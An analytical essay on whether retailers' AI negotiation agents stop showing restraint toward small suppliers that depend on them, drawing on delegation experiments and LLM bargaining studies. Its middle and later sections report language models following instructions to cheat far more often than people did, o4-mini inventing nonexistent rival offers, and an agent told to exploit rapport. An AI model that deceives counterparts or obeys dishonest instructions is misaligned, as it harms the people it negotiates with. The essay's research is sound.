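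The comparison with privacy has limits. Surden is concerned with practical obstacles that society relies on to prevent something it doesn't want. Most people would object to strangers seeing into their bags, but asking a supplier for a better price is ordinary business. The cart firm's owner may have relied on being left alone when she hired staff, but it's hard to believe that lawmakers left small suppliers unprotected because they counted on purchasing managers being too busy to bargain. Surden's argument explains how the suppliers' protection could disappear overnight, but it doesn't establish that they were entitled to it.

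Buyers' lack of time also protected suppliers only from negotiation, which takes longer than dictating terms because somebody has to read the answers. A retailer could print its conditions on the back of an order, as 850 of the roughly 1,200 manufacturers who answered Macaulay's request for documents did. Where its contracts allowed, it could also write to every supplier at once to say that it would now pay after 60 days. Lack of time can't explain why a retailer never sent that letter. The retailer may have thought the letter unfair, or feared losing suppliers it knew too little about to replace.

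Pactum itself says that procurement teams have often put price pressure on smaller suppliers and saved mutually beneficial deals for large ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that buyers left small suppliers alone. Each may be true of different suppliers, or of the same supplier at different times, if a buyer demands a low price at the start and then forgets about the contract.

### A first hearing

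The strongest argument against regretting any loss of protection is that being ignored hurt suppliers. Many of Walmart's small suppliers had signed its standard terms without negotiating, and a supplier that later needed something different had nobody to ask.

The cart firm's work now costs it $80,000 a year. If its costs have risen by 3% a year since it signed the contract five years ago, the same work cost about $69,000 then. Its annual profit has fallen from $31,000 to $20,000 because nobody has renegotiated the price. That $11,000 drop is more than five times what a 2% discount would take. An owner in this position might welcome a negotiation, even with a machine that opens by asking for money.

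Surden's own argument supports this reply. He points out that structural constraints are over-inclusive, meaning they prevent harmless and useful conduct along with the unwanted kind. The cost of a buyer's time prevented not only requests for discounts but also swaps that would have helped both sides. Paying the cart firm a month sooner in return for a discount would have created $600 of surplus, but arranging it would have taken $2,000 of a human buyer's time, whereas software can make the swap worthwhile.

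Pactum argues that its agents can give small suppliers the individual attention that only large ones used to get. It recommends that buyers be open about their budgets and expected volumes, and offer small firms flexible payment schedules and order sizes, as well as longer contracts.

The Tesco investigation also shows that having a human buyer could be of little help to a supplier. One supplier exchanged more than 40 emails with Tesco over five months about a refund of less than £5,000, and at one point sent six reminders before anyone replied. Other suppliers dealt repeatedly with an outsourced payment centre that lacked the authority to settle all their problems. An automated agent that answers at once and can approve refunds within set limits would have been an improvement.

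The value of a hearing depends on what the agent is allowed to concede. If the retailer lets the agent raise the price when a supplier shows that its costs have gone up, the cart firm could recover part of its $11,000. If the agent can only choose between a discount and later payment, the owner gets to negotiate but will probably lose some money by doing so. Surden proposes replacing over-inclusive protection with something narrower, which here would mean allowing the swaps while still stopping a buyer from exploiting a supplier's dependence.

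### Mostly a lack of time

Lack of time is the best-supported explanation for why large companies did not negotiate with tail-end suppliers. The possible savings on a small contract rarely justified a buyer's time, and when negotiating took less time, Honeywell began doing it with firms it had once considered too small to bother with. If a sense of fairness had kept large companies from asking these suppliers for concessions, more of them should have hesitated even after asking became easy.

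Still, the evidence is thin. The companies that bought the software may never have had scruples about small suppliers, while more considerate ones may have stayed away and attracted no press coverage. "We were too busy" is also a comfortable explanation for buyers to give, and it helps Pactum sell its software. And a buyer could run a campaign asking for concessions but still show restraint by setting limits below the most a supplier would bear.

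The evidence for fairness and self-interest comes mainly from other settings. Macaulay interviewed manufacturers more than sixty years ago, Kahneman and colleagues surveyed the public, and Tacon investigated a supermarket's dealings with grocery suppliers. None of them observed a buyer who had time to negotiate with a tail-end supplier, knew it was dependent, and had to decide how hard to press. Old purchasing files could help here. If they showed that the same buyers took no more from dependent firms than from independent ones for similar work, this would suggest that something other than a lack of power had restrained them.

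Restraint with small suppliers was probably most common where someone at the buying company knew the supplier personally, and that person may not have worked in purchasing. A store manager who had seen the cart firm's owner every month for five years might have told head office to leave her price alone, out of loyalty or because he wanted his carts fixed on time. A campaign run from head office can reach the owner without the store manager hearing about it.

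## Does restraint survive delegation to a machine?

Bypassing the store manager is only one of the ways in which a campaign can lose whatever restraint people used to show.

### How a campaign loses the exception

The purchasing manager at head office sets the limits once for every supplier in the campaign. Suppose she tells the agent to ask for 3% off and to settle for no less than 1%. A buyer negotiating with the printing firm would have been thinking about that one company, and might have known something about its accounts. The manager is working from a spreadsheet of 1,000 suppliers that doesn't show how badly each one needs the retailer.

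The agent pursues the target the buyer set. She may never have wanted a 3% discount from a firm that can't afford it, but if she didn't write that down, the agent treats the printing firm like all the others. The firm's owner can tell a scripted agent that the discount would take three eighths of her profit, but this is unlikely to help her.

Afterwards the manager sees totals. Suppose 600 suppliers with contracts averaging $100,000 agree, and the retailer saves 1.5%, or $900,000 a year. Twenty of them depend on the retailer and gave the full 3%, or $60,000 in total. If the agent had spared those twenty, the saving would have been $840,000, or 1.4%. The manager would hardly notice the difference, and she might gladly have given up the $60,000 if asked. She will probably find out only if one of the twenty closes or complains, and a dependent supplier has good reason not to complain.

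No one ever decides to be hard on a weak supplier. But a manager who thought of the problem could prevent the loss of restraint by setting a lower limit for everyone or telling the agent which firms to leave out.

### Gaps in the instructions

Economists call an agreement incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties presumably don't expect delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

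Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. The designer may not think of a case, or may not find it worth writing down. Some conditions are useless in a contract because nobody can check whether they hold. All three reasons apply to a supplier's dependence on the retailer. The manager may not think of it, only a few suppliers in the campaign may be affected, so it may not seem worth specifying, and the retailer's own records don't show it.

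People also leave gaps on purpose, planning to fill them when they know more. A retailer could reasonably run one campaign, look for problems and change the settings before the next. This works for mistakes the retailer can reverse, such as a badly worded email, but not if the first campaign puts a supplier out of business.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and culture supply unwritten terms. An employee told to get 3% off every contract understands that she shouldn't invent a rival's bid, and may also understand that she shouldn't bankrupt a firm that has served the stores well for years. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI that could fill gaps the way people do. A scripted agent can't do this. A language model has at least learned from a great deal of writing about hardship and fairness, but it may not act on any of it when its instructions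 name a savings target.

But shared norms don't always favour the supplier. Employees also learn from their colleagues what the company really wants, and at Tesco some evidently learned to hold on to money the company owed.

It also matters whether the restraint that the software removed was the retailer's or only its buyer's. Economists assume that a human agent has her own aims, which her employer has to align with its own. A buyer who spares the printing firm out of kindness gives away $6,000 a year of her employer's money. If the retailer would have approved, its instructions to the software left out something it cared about. If the retailer wanted the $6,000, the instructions were complete, and the software stopped an employee from being generous at the company's expense. Delegation has failed the retailer only in the first case, though the printing firm loses the same amount in both.

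### Getting someone else to do it

Even a manager who has thought about weak suppliers may treat them worse through an agent than she would in person. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, often close to nothing.

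*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that principals tended to choose the agents who would give away the least, so they did not need to ask for this. A retailer could do the same by renewing its contract with whichever software vendor reports the biggest savings, without ever discussing how the vendor treats weak suppliers. A vendor that keeps 25% of the first year's gains, as Pactum did under one of its old price plans, also has a reason not to raise the subject.

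But the agents in those experiments were people. A retailer's owners already delegated to a purchasing manager, who delegated to buyers, so some of the effect that Hamman and colleagues found was presumably present before software did the negotiating. Delegation also doesn't always reduce giving. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to make the decision themselves. Those who decided for themselves gave less than the agents of those who delegated, possibly because people who want to keep the money also prefer to make the decision.

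The best evidence on delegation to machines concerns cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked Americans to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed either by writing a rule for each number on the die, by choosing a set of example reports for the program to learn from, or by setting a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

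| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through a program, by writing rules | About 75% |
| Through a program, by choosing examples | About 50% |
| Through a program, by setting a goal | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second study, with 801, let people in the delegation groups choose whether to use the program, and the results were nearly the same for the roughly half who used it. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily people could avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the program determine how to get it. The researchers hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75% among the rule writers, who had to state their lies explicitly.

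Buyers give a negotiating agent both rules (its limits) and a goal (its value function). A manager might hesitate to write "take 3% from firms that can't survive without us", but she can get the same result, without seeing it spelled out, by asking the software to save as much as possible within her limits.

Unlike reporting a false die roll, however, asking a supplier for a discount isn't dishonest. A manager who would be comfortable asking the printing firm herself has no discomfort to avoid by delegating, so the result applies mainly to managers who would have held back because pressing a weak supplier felt wrong.

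In two further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for machines. In the die task, they were about as likely to ask a machine to cheat as to ask a person. In the other study, they had to report earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare slightly less of the earnings (82.9%) than people (85.0%).

People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out about 60% to 95%. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, and newer ones may well refuse more often. Still, the human result suggests that a retailer loses a source of restraint when it replaces human buyers, who can ignore an order they dislike or carry it out half-heartedly. Adding a line to the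 user's instructions that explicitly forbade the particular act curbed the models' cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

### Deciding in advance can make people fairer

Other experiments suggest that people may show more restraint when they instruct an agent beforehand. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four such experiments, in which American online workers either played directly or programmed an agent to play for them.

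In the first, 197 people offered a stranger a share of 20 lottery tickets. In the second and third, 198 and 300 people respectively had to accept or refuse an unfair offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. In the fourth, 96 people negotiated the sale of a consignment of mobile phones to a buyer who barely conceded.

| Result | Playing directly | Programming an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.4 | 7.2 |
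| Accepted the unfair offer, second experiment | 62% | 39% |
| Accepted the unfair offer, third experiment | 60% | 45% |
| Reached a deal with the tough buyer | 44% | 23% |

De Melo and colleagues interpret all four results as evidence of greater concern for fairness, but only the higher offers resemble a buyer's restraint. In the other three, people insisted more firmly on fair treatment for themselves. An agent programmed that way would be quicker to reject a supplier's excessive price, but it might not show restraint toward a supplier that had asked for nothing.

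Using an agent also had a modest effect on offers, raising them from 32% to 36% of the tickets. Participants made one offer in an ultimatum game and another in an impunity game, where a recipient who refuses gets nothing but the proposer still keeps his share. A dependent supplier is in a similar position, because refusing a large retailer hurts the supplier far more than the retailer. Offers averaged 8.3 tickets in the ultimatum game but only 5.3 in the impunity game. The recipient's inability to retaliate therefore lowered offers by three tickets, while the proposer's use of an agent raised them by less than one.

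A year later the same researchers published a larger study with 1,225 volunteers, announced in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). It used social dilemmas, in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does worse if all are. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans in groups of four decided whether to turn on the air conditioning when their car stopped. Those who programmed their cars in advance cooperated more than those who chose in the moment. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that this held even when people could reprogram the car during the game, and in an abstract dilemma without cars.

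Players in a social dilemma are equals, and each benefits when the others cooperate. A retailer gains little from the goodwill of one printing firm, so it has less reason to be considerate, whether in advance or later.

Other evidence suggests that delegation makes little difference. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, some participants could secretly let a language model play games for them, and they often did. Payoffs in these games averaged 0.71 on the study's index, compared with 0.69 when everyone knew they were dealing with a person. However, de Melo and colleagues mention earlier work in which people bargained harder through an agent than in person.

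### Why a policy might differ from a single answer

In their third experiment, de Melo and colleagues added a group that used no agent but filled in a form beforehand, stating whether they would accept each possible offer from 0 to 20 tickets. They accepted the unfair offer 46% of the time, almost the same as the 45% for people who programmed an agent. The difference therefore seems to have come from deciding beforehand rather than from using a machine.

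Someone who has to answer for all 21 possible offers needs a rule to make the answers consistent, and a norm such as equal shares provides one, while someone facing a single offer can just ask whether two tickets are better than none. Deciding ahead of time may also make an immediate gain less tempting. The programmers in the second experiment felt more distant from the other player than direct players did, but they cared more about fairness.

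A retailer could benefit from setting its negotiation policy in advance. Tesco's buyers pressed suppliers hardest when they were trying to reach a half-year target. A manager who writes a policy in a quiet week in January might be more considerate than a buyer who is $50,000 short of a target in June.

But the participants saw every case on their form. A purchasing manager setting up a campaign enters an opening request, limits and acceptable trades, and none of these prompts her to consider a supplier that gets 80% of its sales from the retailer. Deciding in advance may make her fairer in the cases she considers, but a dependent supplier is most at risk when she doesn't consider its case.

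This also helps reconcile de Melo's results with those of Köbis and colleagues. De Melo's participants mostly had to specify what the agent would do, whereas in the Köbis study, cheating was worst among people who only had to set a goal. This explains only part of the difference, because people who wrote explicit rules for reporting die rolls still cheated more than people who reported the rolls themselves. Perhaps cheating an experimenter out of a few cents bothered them less than shortchanging another player.

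A considerate policy may not last. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people who interact with an artificial negotiator may change, often dramatically, which tactics they endorse for a representative. A manager who starts with a limit of 1% may reconsider it after a campaign in which most suppliers would have accepted 2%.

### One person's temperament, a thousand suppliers

A considerate manager's attitude can carry over to the agent if she writes its instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Each person wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bigger bonus if their agents captured more of the $4,000.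 Other participants negotiated the same deal in person.

Agents with the same goal reached deals that varied at least as much as those of the human negotiators. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and the content of their instructions explained 63%. The agents had no information about who had instructed them, but *Agentic Interactions* reports that participants' gender and personality still helped predict how well the agents did.

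Even splits also seem to be less common when agents negotiate. According to eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study by a company that sells simulations of buyers, about 35% of the deals between people divided the $4,000 equally, compared with about 14% of those between agents. Both groups earned more by taking more, so this is some evidence that a norm can weaken when people delegate, even if the incentives stay the same. But some people may have split the money evenly because they were tired and it was a convenient place to stop, a reason that wouldn't apply to agents.

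For suppliers, the main difference may be how many of them one person's attitude affects. Suppose a retailer has fifty buyers with twenty small suppliers each, and five of the buyers are ruthless, so a hundred suppliers are treated badly. If instead one manager writes the limits for all 1,000 suppliers, and she is as likely to be ruthless as any of the fifty, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 are treated badly and a 90% chance that none are. The expected number is still a hundred, but a badly treated supplier can no longer hope for a kinder buyer at this retailer next year. The settings also matter. In the simulated negotiations by Liang and Xu, the patience that the instructions gave each agent had more influence on how the gains were divided than any other factor varied.

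None of these experiments tested professional buyers. The participants were mostly members of the public playing for cents, lottery tickets or small bonuses, and none of them had a savings target or a boss. The people on the other side didn't stand to lose a business. A participant who offers a stranger five tickets out of twenty leaves him better off, whereas a buyer who takes 3% from the printing firm leaves its owner worse off. People may be more careful about causing a loss than about withholding a gain, or a professional may have learned not to think about the loss.

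A more relevant experiment would give purchasing managers the files of real small suppliers, some of which depend on the retailer. Half the managers would decide what to ask of each supplier individually, and half would set the limits for an automated campaign covering all of them. If some managers in each half were not told which suppliers are dependent, the results would show whether delegation makes managers less considerate or merely less informed.

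### The case for treating everyone alike

Pactum argues that removing personal influence makes negotiation fairer. It points out that when people negotiate, the history of the relationship, a negotiator's confidence and even the tone of a conversation can affect the terms. Software that applies the same criteria to everyone should avoid these influences. The owner of the cart firm shouldn't get worse terms for being shy, speaking with an accent or never having met the purchasing manager.

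The freedom that lets a buyer be lenient also lets her play favourites. Suppose a retailer's buyer has 100 small suppliers, ten of which depend on the retailer. She leaves ten suppliers' prices alone, but only four of those are dependent. The other six are comfortable firms whose owners take her to dinner. Software then takes over and asks all 100 suppliers for 3% off.

Four dependent suppliers have lost real protection, and six strong ones have lost a favour they didn't deserve. The other six dependent suppliers had no protection to lose, because the buyer had never got to know their owners. In the retailer's records, all ten spared suppliers would look the same, as firms whose prices nobody had pushed down, so a retailer that wants to end the favouritism will find it hard to keep the leniency.

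The same criteria can still have very unequal effects. The table shows the effect of a 3% discount on the two sign-makers and the shelving manufacturer described earlier, assuming both businesses keep 8% of their sales as profit.

| | Sign-makers | Shelving manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly sales | $200,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Sales to the retailer | $10,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Yearly profit | $16,000 | $200,000 |
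| Cost of the discount | $300 | $60,000 |
| Share of profit lost | 2% | 30% |

The sign-makers and the shelving manufacturer may also end up with different discounts. If the agent can settle for anything from 1% to 3%, the sign-makers can offer 1% and walk away if it refuses. The shelving manufacturer needs the retailer's business, so its owner may accept 3% rather than risk a counteroffer. The supplier with fewer alternatives then gets worse terms, even though the process and criteria are the same for both. If software takes charm and old friendships out of a negotiation, bargaining power may count for more.

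A supplier's confidence still affects the outcome. The supplier in Pactum's illustration who bargained a 2% request down to 1.5% would have given the full 2% if its owner had been too timid to make a counteroffer. Choosing from a menu probably rewards boldness less than a phone call would, which supports part of Pactum's claim.

Consistency would help dependent suppliers if the criteria took dependence into account. A rule capping the request at 1% for any firm that gets more than half its sales from the retailer would cover all ten of the buyer's dependent suppliers, including the six she had never got to know.

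## How do language models bargain when one side is weaker?

Most suppliers in a campaign today deal with a script that follows the buyer's limits. A buyer could instead let a language model choose the offers. How hard the agent presses a weak supplier would then depend partly on the model's tendencies, which the retailer may not have examined. Researchers have tested these tendencies in simulated negotiations, though mostly with models that newer ones have replaced.

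### A person facing a chatbot

In *Brave new procurement deals*, Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) had people play a supplier while a ChatGPT-based chatbot played the buyer. They ran two experiments in a laboratory with business students and a third online with professional negotiators. They instructed the chatbot to be competitive in some negotiations and collaborative in others.

The competitive chatbot got bigger discounts and better payment terms than the collaborative one, and it finished sooner. But the suppliers who dealt with the collaborative chatbot trusted it more, were happier with the outcome and were more eager to negotiate with it again. Suppliers also tended to match the competitive chatbot's tone, writing more insistently and trying to intimidate it.

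A buyer that tells its agent to be competitive therefore gains money now and loses some goodwill. The value of that goodwill depends on whether the supplier can leave. The sign-makers, who get only 5% of their sales from the retailer, might ignore its next email if the first chat annoyed them. The shelving manufacturer, which gets 80% of its sales there, will answer the next email whatever it thinks of the chatbot. So a buyer that cares only about money has the least reason to be collaborative with its most dependent suppliers.

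Herold and colleagues also varied what the supplier was selling. Some negotiations were about non-critical items, which a buyer can get from many firms, and others were about bottleneck items, which few firms can supply. A bottleneck supplier should be able to hold out for better terms, but the researchers found no significant effect of item type. The effect may have been too small to detect, or the participants may not have used the strength their role gave them. If they didn't use it, a good bargaining position may be of little help to an owner who doesn't realise she has one.

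The participants had no firm of their own to lose, so they may have conceded more easily than real owners would. The experiments compared two chatbots with each other, not with a human buyer, so they show that the instructions matter but not that a supplier does worse against software than against a person. The field experiment by Cui and colleagues did compare chatbots with human buyers, and suppliers quoted higher prices to a plain chatbot than to a person.

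### Warm manners and hard terms

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether a buyer can get both the competitive chatbot's terms and the collaborative one's goodwill. It reports on a competition held in February 2025, in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for agents that then bargained with one another over the price of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so differences in their results came mostly from the instructions. The first version of the paper covered about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000.

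The researchers used another model to score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and interest in the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. Warm agents reached more deals. They also earned more points in the negotiations over the tenancy and the job, where the two sides could trade one issue against another. But among only the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more. Warm agents did well overall because fewer of their negotiations broke down.

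Suppose a ruthless agent takes 60% of the surplus when it makes a deal, but half its counterparts walk away, so it gets 30% on average. A warm agent that takes 45% and closes 80% of its deals averages 36%. But against suppliers who can't walk away, both agents close every deal, so the ruthless one gets 60% and the warm one 45%. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes a similar caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that someone with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even when the other side is cold or disrespectful.

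MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport as a therapist would, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It reached deals, took a good share of the gains and left its counterparts satisfied.

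Agents that talk warmly often offer more generous terms too. Warm agents took less from each deal in the competition, and the collaborative chatbot got smaller discounts from Herold's suppliers. But "Therapist 2.0" shows that an agent can be instructed to do one without the other.

If a sympathetic agent asks the owner of the freezer-repair firm how business is going, she might say that her bank has just cut her overdraft. A generous buyer would use this to help her, while an agent with instructions like those of "Therapist 2.0" would use it to get a larger discount. Both conversations would feel equally kind up to that point, and she could tell them apart only by working out what the new terms cost her.

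A survey of suppliers might not reveal the difference either. The satisfaction scores in the competition came from the counterpart agents, but Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the agents and found a correlation of 0.54 between human and AI ratings. Suppliers might therefore give a pleasant agent good ratings even if it took most of the surplus.

### Ignoring a weak position is not restraint

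Some models seem not to react to weakness. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 negotiated the sale of a house, each playing both buyer and seller. The buyer could pay at most $235,000, and the seller would accept no less than $225,000. People who had bargained over the same house in an earlier experiment typically settled halfway, at $230,000.

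The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make one side strong or weak. The strong seller had plenty of interested buyers and no need to sell soon. The weak seller was determined to sell the house during a recession. The strong buyer was an investor with several other houses to choose from, while the weak buyer had small children, an impatient wife and no other house to consider. The table shows the median prices when the models also had details of the house and recent sales nearby.

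| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

A weak seller would be expected to get less than a strong one, and a weak buyer to pay more. Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers followed this pattern, paying more when they were weak. With GPT-4o-mini the buyer got the whole surplus every time, and with GPT-4.1-nano the seller did. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got $8,700 more than the confident one.

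This doesn't show that the models were going easy on weaker sellers. A buyer shows restraint when it knows it could press further and chooses not to. Here, the instructions told each agent only about its own position, so a buyer didn't know that the seller was desperate unless the seller revealed it. The seller's lowest acceptable price was also $225,000 in both cases. Only the story made the seller weaker, so an agent that looked only at the numbers had no reason to bargain differently. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to adapt as people do, but their human data come only from the version in which neither side was stronger, so we don't know how people would have bargained in the others.

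An agent that ignores bargaining power can harm weak suppliers more than strong ones. Suppose it offers every cart-repair firm $70,000 a year. A firm with other customers refuses, but a firm with none accepts and works at a loss. The offer harms only the dependent firm, though the agent knows nothing about either. If the agent offered both firms $95,000, the dependent firm would do well, but only until someone changed the settings or the model. Restraint would require the agent to know that the dependent firm would accept as little as $65,000 and still offer it more.

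An agent can also be lenient because it stops bargaining too soon. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave buyers' agents different budgets for the same products and told them to get the lowest price they could. Agents with large budgets tended to accept an offer as soon as it was affordable. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. This benefited the sellers, but it resulted from the agents' lack of effort rather than consideration for the sellers.

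Larger and more recent models do respond to a weak position when it is given as a number. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each of them was. An agent with a patience of 0.9 valued a deal one round later at 90% of the same deal now, and one with a patience of 0.4 at 40%. Delay hurts the less patient agent more, which weakens its position.

| | Seller's share in theory | Seller's share in the negotiations |
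|---|---|---|
| Impatient seller, patient buyer | about 9% | 29% |
| Patient seller, impatient buyer | about 87% | 60% |

The weaker side did worse than the stronger one, but not nearly as badly as theory predicts. All nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, pulled the result towards an even split. This could help weak suppliers, whatever its cause. But the results don't establish that any of the models held back, because agents that can't work out how strong they are would also end up near the middle. Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning described the balance of patience most directly, and it opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, which is evidence against restraint.

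Models sometimes invent a strong bargaining position too. Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini made up an alternative to the deal 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. A retailer's agent that did this might tell the printing firm about a cheaper rival that doesn't exist, and the firm's owner couldn't check.

A single negotiation is little evidence of how an agent would treat a supplier it deals with all year. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine business, where it must order goods and keep the machine stocked. Andon Labs later extended the simulation to a full year and added a version in which several agents compete. *AutoVend* (2026), a review of such tests, explains that an agent's score depends mainly on how much money its business makes over time. An agent that got lower prices by pressing a struggling supplier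 would therefore score higher than one that held back, unless holding back earned more money later.

Early models had more basic problems in that simulation. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business, all within about 18 simulated days. For a supplier, this confusion would have been a greater risk than the agent's bargaining.

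### When the other side has the better agent

A supplier can also use its own agent, but it may lose money if the buyer's agent is better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without checking back. The employees carried out the deals from one market, in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

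Anthropic also ran three simulated markets with the same people and goods. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having Opus was worth 12% to 13% of that to either side. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

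Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, whereas a supplier sees only the contract it signs.

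People may barely notice $2.68 on a second-hand toy, but the owner of a small firm would certainly notice if her price fell by 13%. She wouldn't know, though, how much of the fall a better agent would have prevented.

Zhu and colleagues found larger effects with older models. They had nine models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, bargain over cars, electronics and houses. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, buyers got about 6% off the list price. Against sellers that used GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models, the same buyer got 11% to 17% off. These sellers took in 9.5% less on average, and those using GPT-3.5 took in 14% less. Buyers with a weak model paid only about 2% more.

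The loss is worse than it sounds because the comparison uses what buyers paid rather than sellers' profits. The printing firm makes a yearly profit of $16,000 on sales of $200,000. If its revenue fell by 9.5%, or $19,000, it would lose $3,000 a year.

The seller's model also affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model altered the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. This may be because the bargaining started from a list price, which a seller could defend by refusing to lower it. A campaign starts from an existing contract, so a supplier's agent might be able to defend its current terms in the same way.

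Liang and Xu found that a company's stronger models usually got better deals than its weaker ones. Against a buyer that used GPT-5.2, a seller with the smaller GPT-5-mini kept 48% of the surplus and one with GPT-5.2 kept 62%. Across companies, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it bargained. The table shows the seller's share when the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with one another and with themselves, calculated from Liang and Xu's results.

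| Seller's model | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer uses Gemini 3 Pro | Buyer uses Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 46% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 46% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Max | 34% | 21% | 9% |

Qwen3-Max was by far the worst seller, but as a buyer it left sellers the smallest share. Liang and Xu consider Gemini 3 Pro the strongest of the three models because it had the highest average shares against the other companies' models. Those averages overstate its strength because they include games in which it bought from Qwen3-Max, an opponent Qwen3-Max couldn't face. When selling to the same opponent, GPT-5.2 did about as well as Gemini or slightly better.

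All of these models are at least a year old, and Liang and Xu expect such rankings to change with new releases. The more lasting point is that a model can be good at buying but bad at selling, so a supplier can't assume that a model that bargains well for a retailer would do as well for the supplier.

### Would an agent help a small supplier?

The printing firm can subscribe to many of the same models as a large retailer, so a worse agent is probably its easiest disadvantage to remove. But a better agent doesn't bring it new customers.

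Suppose the retailer uses Gemini 3 Pro to reopen the cart firm's price from scratch, and the firm's agent keeps either 46% or 21% of the surplus, as in the table above. If the firm has other customers, its reservation point is $85,000 and there is a surplus of $20,000 to bargain over, compared with a reservation point of $65,000 and a surplus of $40,000 if it has none.

| Seller's share of the surplus | Price for the firm with other customers | Price for the firm without them |
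|---|---|---|
| 46% | $94,200 | $83,400 |
| 21% | $89,200 | $73,400 |

The better agent is worth $10,000 a year to the dependent firm, twice as much as to the independent firm. But the dependent firm with the better agent still gets a lower price than the independent firm with the worse one. These prices are illustrative, because Liang and Xu gave both sides an outside option of zero and so didn't test how the models handle unequal alternatives.

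#### The risk of a ruinous deal

An agent can also accept a deal that its owner would have refused. Nearly all the loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's study involved the weakest tier of models. Among that tier's three models, 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in such contracts, as did 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's but only 2.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Of the three, only Gemini 2.5 Flash works through a problem step by step before answering.

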